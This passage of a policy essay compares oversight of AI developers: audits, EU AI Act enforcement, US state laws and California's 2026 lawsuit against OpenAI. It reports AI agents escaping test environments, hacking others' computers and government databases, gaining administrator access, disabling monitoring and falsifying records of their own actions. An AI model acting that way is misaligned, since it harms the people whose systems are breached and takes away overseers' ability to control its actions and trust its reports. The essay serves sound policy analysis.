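Some of what AI evaluators examine can be checked by a second team, much like a pollution reading. The team can check whether a developer ran the safety tests it described, what share of its agents' activity the monitoring software covered, or how many days it took to repair a known flaw. OpenAI, for example, re-checked the transcripts it had given the Hugging Face investigators and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. An independent body could repeat a random fifth of such checks and rerun some of an evaluator's tests on the same saved version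 of a model. This would catch careless or dishonest work, but it would not show whether the tests had measured the right danger.

Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all qualified to do much the same job. AI has only a handful of evaluators, and their skills differ, so random assignment might give biologists the task of examining monitoring software. A public body could instead choose among the evaluators qualified for each task. This would keep the most important benefit of random assignment here, which is that the developer can't pick a lenient evaluator.

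The auditors in the experiment were paid from research funds, so it does not show how to finance such audits permanently. A compulsory fee on developers is one possibility.

Even with honest reports, a regulator would still have to be willing to act on them. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the study, so their owners knew a bad reading could lead to the same penalty. A regulator of AI developers would need the equivalent power to stop a release or shut down a model, and a rule defining which test results justify using it.

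## The European Union's powers over general-purpose AI models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to require a company to withdraw an AI model from the European market. It can also demand the company's documents, test its models and fine it. The AI Act, a 2024 EU law, gives the Commission these powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. They cover "providers" of general-purpose models, meaning companies that develop such models and offer them in the EU, wherever they are based.

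Every provider must publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy, and most must also keep technical documentation. The Act classes the most capable models as carrying "systemic risk", which includes large-scale cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. Their providers must also test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, protect them from cyberattack and report serious incidents, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. The duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

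### From a request for documents to a fine

The main powers are in Article 91, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101 of the Act.

| Step | Article | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 91 | Demand the provider's documentation and anything else needed to check compliance | The request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines |
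| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so | The information received is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures | 93 | Require the provider to meet its basic duties or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" |
| Restriction | 93 | Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The step must be necessary and appropriate |
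| Fine | 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission can fine a provider solely for ignoring a request, giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. It can also negotiate before taking formal action. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk during those talks, the Commission can make the offer legally binding, and the provider can't then narrow it on its own.

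In July 2026 the Commission adopted detailed rules for evaluations and fines, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules let the Commission ask for as much access as a provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The provider may not impose limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which stops the provider from studying the tests and training a later model to pass them. Transluce, by contrast, needs OpenAI's permission for any extra access.

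The Commission has to judge for itself when a concern is serious enough to justify measures under Article 93, and a provider can dispute that judgement.

The Commission could fine a provider with €20 billion in worldwide turnover in the previous financial year up to €600 million, or 3% of that turnover. The alternative cap of €15 million is higher only for companies with turnover below €500 million. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days of sales, or five to six days for a company whose revenue has doubled since the previous year. Some companies might rather pay that than delay an important model by a month, so the power to restrict a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

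But Article 93 only lets the Commission request a restriction and fine a provider that refuses. The July rules also let the Commission order a provider to keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission can do this before it opens formal proceedings, based only on an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

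Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can see the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the evidence, except the Commission's internal papers, if they promise to keep it confidential. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, but each formal step, such as a new information request, restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years.

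The Commission's power to publish is weaker than its other powers. It may disclose a company's confidential information during proceedings if there is an overriding interest in doing so, after giving the company a chance to object. This is better for the public than OpenAI's agreements, under which the company requests the redactions. But none of the four articles requires the Commission to publish an evaluation, and any experts it appoints must keep sensitive information confidential. Outsiders could therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation than from one of METR's voluntary reports.

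### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model or assess a risk. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, provides much of that detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse still have the legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

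The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signatories of the Code promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

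Both exceptions are reasonable, since a minor update may not need a full outside test and good evaluators are scarce. But the company initially decides whether its new model is similar enough to an old one, or whether a candidate evaluator is qualified. The Code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not define this in practical terms. They proposed their three access levels partly to fill that gap.

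After release, signatories are also supposed to give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including its chains of thought and a version with few safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. Signatories also promise that they will normally not delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises are close to the safe harbour that researchers asked developers for in 2024, but they cover only the evaluators a company admits, so other researchers gain little.

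Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, told Portuguese journalists in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate these models and try to make them misbehave, but it does not explicitly say that outsiders must do the testing. Only the Code makes that commitment explicit. Meta could therefore argue that thorough internal tests are enough, and the Commission would have to persuade a court otherwise.

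### What the Commission has done with its powers

In May 2026, the Commission could not yet enforce the rules, so it had to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings about it. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

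The Commission first formally used the new powers in late August. A spokesman said it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. In one, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

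Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission did not send its security requests to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Commission's guidance calls such dialogue its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). A company therefore has a reason to cooperate informally, since it may avoid a formal demand, but outsiders can't see what the company disclosed in those talks or what the Commission accepted.

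OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The AI Office later sent both companies information requests because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. OpenAI referred Representative Casar to published reports, but doing the same with the Commission would be risky because an incomplete reply can lead to a fine.

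On 6 November the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed (Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). The Commission received their replies on 24 November (KultureGeek, *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*). In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

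By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any evaluation, order or fine under its powers over general-purpose models. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act. But Article 93 seems to require an evaluation before the Commission can demand that a provider reduce a systemic risk. To get OpenAI to contain its agents better, the Commission would have to evaluate a model first, obtain a voluntary commitment or use one of its harsher powers.

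### Staff and evidence

Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough technical staff to check what the companies tell it. It has to compete for specialists with the companies it regulates, and a legal right to inspect a model's weights is of little use if nobody in the office can interpret them. In September the Commission announced that it was building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. The Commission can also appoint outside evaluators and draw on a scientific panel of 60 experts, who can alert it to risks.

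The Commission may find it hard to appoint outside experts. When it judges whether an expert is independent, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have recent agreements with developers. The rule addresses a real conflict of interest and does not automatically exclude them, but applying it strictly could rule out the people with the most experience of testing unreleased models. The Commission could reduce the problem by paying for some evaluators who work only for public bodies.

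A larger staff would still depend heavily on what companies record and how they define their terms. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers largely decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose that these are choices. Two companies might both report that a model "passed" its hacking tests, though one stopped after 50 attempts and the other after 5,000. The Commission could request both figures under Article 91, but it would have to know that the difference mattered. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring every company to make the same ones.

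Virkkunen has acknowledged that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A fine for concealing an incident can't make a company report one it hasn't noticed. Employees can also alert the Commission through the whistleblower channel, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints through a channel that opened on 31 July (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). But neither group is guaranteed to see what happens in an internal test. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside developers, which would give the Commission a chance to see problems before anyone reports them.

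### Models that stay inside the company

The Act's limited reach over internal models is a serious legal weakness. It mainly regulates models that companies put on the market, and it exempts earlier research, testing and development. That matters for the Hugging Face attack, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the summer's incidents at all.

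The Commission could plausibly answer that Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. People familiar with the planned proceedings told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The case would be easier to make for the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, than for the rest. The attack took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

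A court may settle the point, but until then a developer can argue that its most capable internal model falls outside the Act as long as it stays internal. Voluntary access has so far gone further than the law in this respect, since METR examined such models at four companies in the spring with the companies' consent.

### Pressure from Washington and from industry

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could increase tensions with the United States. The Commission might delay a justified case or settle for a modest fine because of a trade dispute. Companies also want more say over the rules. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight (Borak, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*,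 2026). By late November, civil society groups were urging European leaders to support full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

Political pressure has not stopped the Commission from enforcing its other laws. In July 2026, after its fine on X had already provoked a dispute with Washington, it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Neither case proves that the Commission will be as firm about AI, where Europe depends on American companies for most of the leading models. Companies and complainants can at least challenge many of the Commission's decisions in court, whereas nobody could appeal when Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests.

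### The Digital Omnibus

Legislators can also postpone or weaken binding rules. Besides general-purpose models, the AI Act regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The final law postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first rules were due to apply.

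The delay is 16 months for the first group and a year for the second. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 will not have the protection that the original law would have provided. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, which may make them less willing to do so next time. The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

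The proposal took about eight months to pass and needed the approval of both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Opponents could read it, campaign against it and find out how their representatives voted. Legislators also added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

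Meta, by contrast, did not need to publish a draft or win anyone else's vote to loosen its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025. Legislators postponed the AI Act's original deadlines through a public process, and companies with good lobbyists can influence such a process more easily than job applicants can. But the Commission could not postpone the duties alone, and it has to apply the new dates unless legislators vote to change them again.

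## American laws and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the same day OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The state had enacted SB 53, a law on frontier AI developers, the year before, but it sued under two older, more general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information. It does not give any official the right to test a model, which the European Commission has.

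### What the state laws require

| Law | What it does | Who picks and pays an outside assessor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Makes developers publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents | It does not require one | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Imposes similar duties, with faster incident reports to a new state office | It does not require one | Takes effect in January 2027 |
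| Illinois's SB 315 | Makes large developers undergo an annual independent audit | The developer | Audits from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | Lets the state designate independent verifiers | The developer, if it decides to hire one | Passed in September 2026 |
| California's AB 1405 | Sets up a state register of AI auditors | Whoever commissions the audit | Passed in September 2026 |

SB 53's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. If it makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new model and say how far outside evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe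 what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

A developer that turned away every outside evaluator could therefore comply with SB 53 by disclosing that it had done so. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty for breaking a framework gives a company's promises some legal force, although the company can still write a weaker framework.

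Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers only four situations:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
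- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, conclude that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. The fourth category comes closest to applying, because some agents falsified records of their own actions during a test of hacking ability, not of deception. But someone would have to show that this made a catastrophe materially more likely. So the law probably did not cover the best-known loss of control over AI agents so far, although it was intended to cover such events.

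New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to follow SB 53 more closely, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them and publish annual reports. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI discovered its role in the July attack on 20 July. If both laws had applied, it would have had until 23 July to tell New York and until 4 August to tell California. It announced the attack on 21 July, before either deadline, but a deadline matters more when nobody outside the company has noticed the incident.

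Illinois is the only one of these three states whose law requires an outside audit, but developers there will choose their own auditors. California's two September laws could help them choose a good auditor but don't require them to. An early version of AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let anyone report their misconduct to it. That would make careless auditors easier to spot, but a developer might also use the information to find a lenient one.

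An audit law must also specify what the auditor may see. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying the auditor's access to the model, the number of questions and the computing power. Auditors measuring whether a model treated two groups differently gained more from extra data and computing power than from deeper access. In another simulation, where a dishonest developer passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to a different one, access to the model's internal layers mattered most. Both simulations used small models trained for the purpose, so the results are only a rough guide to auditing a frontier model, but they suggest that an auditor who sees only a model's answers would struggle to catch a developer that cheats.

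### Congress and attempts to override state law

House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, in July 2026. Like the federal whistleblower bill, it will lapse in early January unless it passes first. Some federal bills would require audits of frontier developers, according to Goyal and colleagues. Barmann (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress on the day California sued, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

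Companies may support a federal law partly because it could replace differing state laws. In 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it 99 to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told other agencies to put financial pressure on states that had them. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade judges. Illinois and California passed their 2026 laws despite the order.

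There are reasonable arguments for a single national rule. A developer trains one model for the whole country, and three deadlines for reporting the same incident add paperwork without necessarily adding safety. But if Congress overrode the state laws before agreeing on duties of its own, it would remove modest obligations without replacing them. The wording of the override would also matter. A clause aimed at laws that single out AI might not affect California's suit, which relies on laws that apply to every business.

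### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

California had already obtained some enforceable promises from OpenAI in October 2025, when the company turned its business into a public benefit corporation that could raise money more easily. State attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI's nonprofit parent held charitable assets, so California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could both have sued to stop the plan. California Attorney General Rob Bonta investigated and negotiated for about a year and a half. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes the promises in broad terms: OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritize safety and stay in California.

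The most specific conditions concerned the Safety and Security Committee, which the three dismissed researchers wrote to and which will receive Transluce's full findings. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend the company's board meetings without being a member. On questions of safety or security, the company's directors must consider the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

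OpenAI set up the committee voluntarily in 2024 and could have closed it, as Google closed its ethics council. Since October 2025, OpenAI would break a commitment to two attorneys general if it took away the committee's power to halt a release, and they could go to court over it. The committee kept the same members but became harder to ignore because OpenAI could no longer change its powers alone.

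The arrangement has gaps. The committee is still part of OpenAI, and at first almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two Foundation directors would not sit on both boards. The power to halt a release would not by itself have prevented the July attack, because the main model involved was still in testing. The attorneys general could set conditions only because OpenAI needed them not to object to its restructuring plan. They would have had no such leverage over Meta or xAI, which had no charity to restructure.

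### What California alleges

By early September 2026 Bonta was investigating OpenAI, whose restructuring he had cleared less than a year before, as Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes in its summary of a Politico report. Attorneys general elsewhere had also demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September and sued the company seven weeks later.

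The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, after deliberately removing safeguards that it builds into its public products. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers. The state accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control and constant monitoring.

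California also describes a pattern of other incidents, including intrusions into foreign government databases that held health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. It says OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These are cases that OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains, and some may have been trivial.

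The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, NPR reports.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he also pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports published since July, and to stronger safeguards.

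The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they should not have entered. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. OpenAI could therefore argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but American courts have long been wary of that defence. In the negligence case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few other owners supplied them.

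Bonta sued OpenAI even though a regulator may go easy on an industry its government depends on. AI companies based in California have attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that he repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. A defendant in a California court normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it or argue that it has no legal basis. It will probably be a long time before a court decides whether the allegations are true.

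### The two legal theories

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, not that a particular customer relied on them and lost money. The claim therefore depends on how far OpenAI's testing differed from its description of that testing. If OpenAI promised constant monitoring and its records show that nobody was watching for days at a time, the state has a strong case even if no customer noticed. OpenAI could reply that it also published many warnings about its models, so a reasonable reader would not have thought the tests were risk-free.

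The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, the Foundation and the company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be 80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000, which is insignificant for OpenAI. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of misleading statements a company made to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

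A public nuisance is something that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. California argues that unsafe AI testing threatens anyone with an internet-connected computer, and that the danger outweighs the social value of such testing. If California wins, a judge could order OpenAI to remove the danger. The nuisance claim may matter more than the penalties because such an order could set conditions for how OpenAI contains and monitors its agents.

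The public nuisance claim is also the less certain one. California courts have applied public nuisance law to a product before, holding three companies liable for promoting lead paint they knew was dangerous for use inside homes. That may be why the state stresses that OpenAI acted knowingly. But in 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI can also argue that the attack is over and that it has since strengthened its safeguards, so a judge has nothing left to stop. The state would answer that OpenAI is still training and testing more capable models.

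Neither claim is for breach of the 2025 restructuring agreement or depends on the attack having been a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Bonta could act under older laws when SB 53 did not clearly apply, but developers can learn very little from those laws in advance about what they must do. OpenAI could read SB 53 to find out when to report an incident, but it can't look up how much monitoring keeps a hacking test from becoming a public nuisance.

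### What a court can make OpenAI hand over

Before Bonta sued, he could subpoena OpenAI, but if the company refused to comply, he would have had to go to court. Now that he has sued, each side can obtain evidence from the other through discovery. The state can demand documents and data, put written questions to the company and question its staff under oath. If OpenAI objects, a judge rules on the objection. The judge can fine a company that disobeys an order and, in serious cases, treat a disputed fact as proven against it.

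| | Outside investigators in August | California in discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Read what OpenAI supplied, in its offices | Can demand copies and give them to its own experts |
| The unreleased model | Could not run it | Can ask a judge to order a supervised inspection |
| Staff | Spoke to nine researchers by agreement | Can question relevant witnesses under oath |
| Subjects | Seven agreed questions | Anything relevant to the claims |
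| Disagreements | OpenAI decided | A judge decides |

The state could also question the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A confidentiality agreement would not normally excuse a witness from answering a relevant question, although a judge could keep the answer secret. OpenAI must also preserve evidence that may matter to the case, so it can't delete the July records or the encrypted model.

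These powers don't guarantee that the public will learn more. OpenAI can keep its lawyers' advice private and ask the judge for an order protecting its trade secrets. Evidence the state receives stays private until someone uses it in court, and even then a judge can seal part of it. If the two sides settle early, most of it may never become public. Bonta could make publication a condition of settling, but he might prefer money or stricter safeguards.

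Litigation can also be slow. Santa Clara County began the lead paint case in 2000, the trial took place in 2013 and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. A similar delay would make any order about the models of 2026 irrelevant. Early requests for evidence could produce useful information within months, but the state would need someone who could read more than a thousand transcripts. The August investigators were specialists, and even they could analyse the transcripts only with the help of OpenAI's own model.

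### Whether the suit discourages openness

California based part of its case on OpenAI's own publications. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited both against the company. OpenAI's spokesman cited the reports published since July as evidence of good conduct.

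If OpenAI had published less, California would have had less to quote in its lawsuit. A cautious lawyer at another developer might therefore advise colleagues to run fewer tests that could produce embarrassing results, keep shorter records and turn down outside investigators, whose reports may later become evidence. Voluntary openness would then shrink even if no manager decided to hide a danger, and the public would lose information that no law requires companies to disclose.

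It is unclear how strong this effect is. After Bonta served his subpoena, OpenAI published both of the findings he later cited, so the threat of legal action did not stop it from publishing. But a company that has just had a famous accident has unusual reasons to look open. The threat is more likely to deter a developer whose incidents nobody has heard about. If California's description of OpenAI's subpoena answers is accurate, it also suggests that a company can publish findings of its own choosing while giving officials very little of what they ask for.

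Developers are deterred from disclosing incidents partly because disclosure is voluntary. If every developer had to report every serious escape from a test environment, silence would be illegal, and an honest company would not give its competitors an advantage by speaking first. SB 53 already works this way for false assurances. A company worried about deception claims might prefer to promise nothing, but a large developer in California has to publish a safety framework. For incidents, the state would need a wider definition that covers unauthorised access to outside systems even when nobody is hurt, but excludes minor faults so that officials don't receive more reports than they can handle.

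Legislators could protect a report without excusing the conduct it describes. Federal law bars people who sue for damages after an air accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report as evidence, but they can still prove the same facts in other ways. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives much of the penalty for companies that find their own violations, disclose them within 21 days and promptly correct them. The agency can still recover any profit from the violations, and the waiver doesn't cover those that cause serious harm.

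A similar rule for AI could reduce penalties for a developer that reports an incident promptly, preserves the logs and warns the victims. Full immunity would be a mistake, since a company could then attack a hospital's computers by accident, publish a vague paragraph about it and owe nothing. The protection should also depend on how detailed the report is, because other developers can learn little from a list of 80 incidents with no explanations.

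Penalties for concealment would make silence riskier. Suppose a company would lose *D* in fines and damages if it disclosed an incident. If it hides the incident, there is a probability *p* that someone finds out, and the company then pays *D* plus an extra penalty *H*. Hiding is cheaper on average when

*p*(*D* + *H*) < *D*

If disclosure would cost $10 million and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the extra penalty for hiding must exceed $90 million before disclosure is cheaper. If the chance is one in two, the extra penalty must exceed $10 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million. With an extra penalty of that size, hiding is cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above about 91%.

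The calculation leaves out reputation and the possibility that a court finds more than one violation, but it still shows why raising fines alone is inefficient. Protecting employees, preserving logs and letting inspectors look for unreported incidents all make discovery more likely, so a smaller fine is enough to make disclosure cheaper than concealment. Reducing *D* for companies that report promptly has the same effect, provided that companies that conceal an incident don't get the reduction.

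## When voluntary openness lasts and when it is withdrawn

The main cases compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the scrutineer | What the scrutineer sees | Who controls publication | Who pays | What follows a refusal | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey | OpenAI | Prompts and model replies | OpenAI | OpenAI | Nothing | One survey and a follow-up |
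| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta at first, later the board and its trustees | Disputed posts | The board | Meta, through a trust | Meta breaks its own charter | As long as Meta keeps funding it |
| Typical pre-release test | The developer | An unreleased model's replies | The developer reviews or approves reports | The developer, donors or taxpayers | Nothing | Days or weeks |
| METR's spring risk report | METR and four companies, by agreement | Internal models and company information | METR, after redactions | Donors, with free model use | A silent exit | One study |
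| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts | The investigators, after broad redactions | The investigators' organisations, with free model use | Nothing | Six days on site |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic | Most of what risk staff see, except model architecture | METR, after narrow redactions | Donors | No reported penalty | Not reported |
| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI | Selected models, tests and documents | Transluce, except on internal-only models | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | Transluce can report it | Six weeks |
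| Research on Facebook and Twitter before EU law | The researchers or the platform | Public posts and advertisements | The researchers | The researchers' funders | Nothing | Until the platform ended it |
| Responsible Care's original codes | Nobody, as members assessed themselves | Members' own practices | The association and its members | Members | Expulsion, which never happened | From 1989 until new rules by 2002 |
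| EU access to platform data | Researchers apply, and a regulator decides on non-public data | Public and some non-public data | The researchers | The researchers' funders | Fines or a court order | While the law stands |
| EU powers over AI models | The European Commission | Documents, models and weights | The Commission, which must protect secrets | Taxpayers | Fines or withdrawal of the model | While the law stands |
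| Gujarat's audits, old system | The factory | Emissions | The state regulator | The factory | Closure or loss of utilities | Up to three years per auditor |
| Gujarat's audits in the trial | The research team, at random | Emissions | The state regulator | A central fund | Closure or loss of utilities | Two years |
| Air-accident investigation | Federal law | Wreckage, records and sworn testimony | The NTSB | Taxpayers | A court order | While the law stands |
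| California's suit against OpenAI | The attorney general | Anything relevant to the claims | A judge can seal evidence | Taxpayers | Court penalties | Until the case ends |

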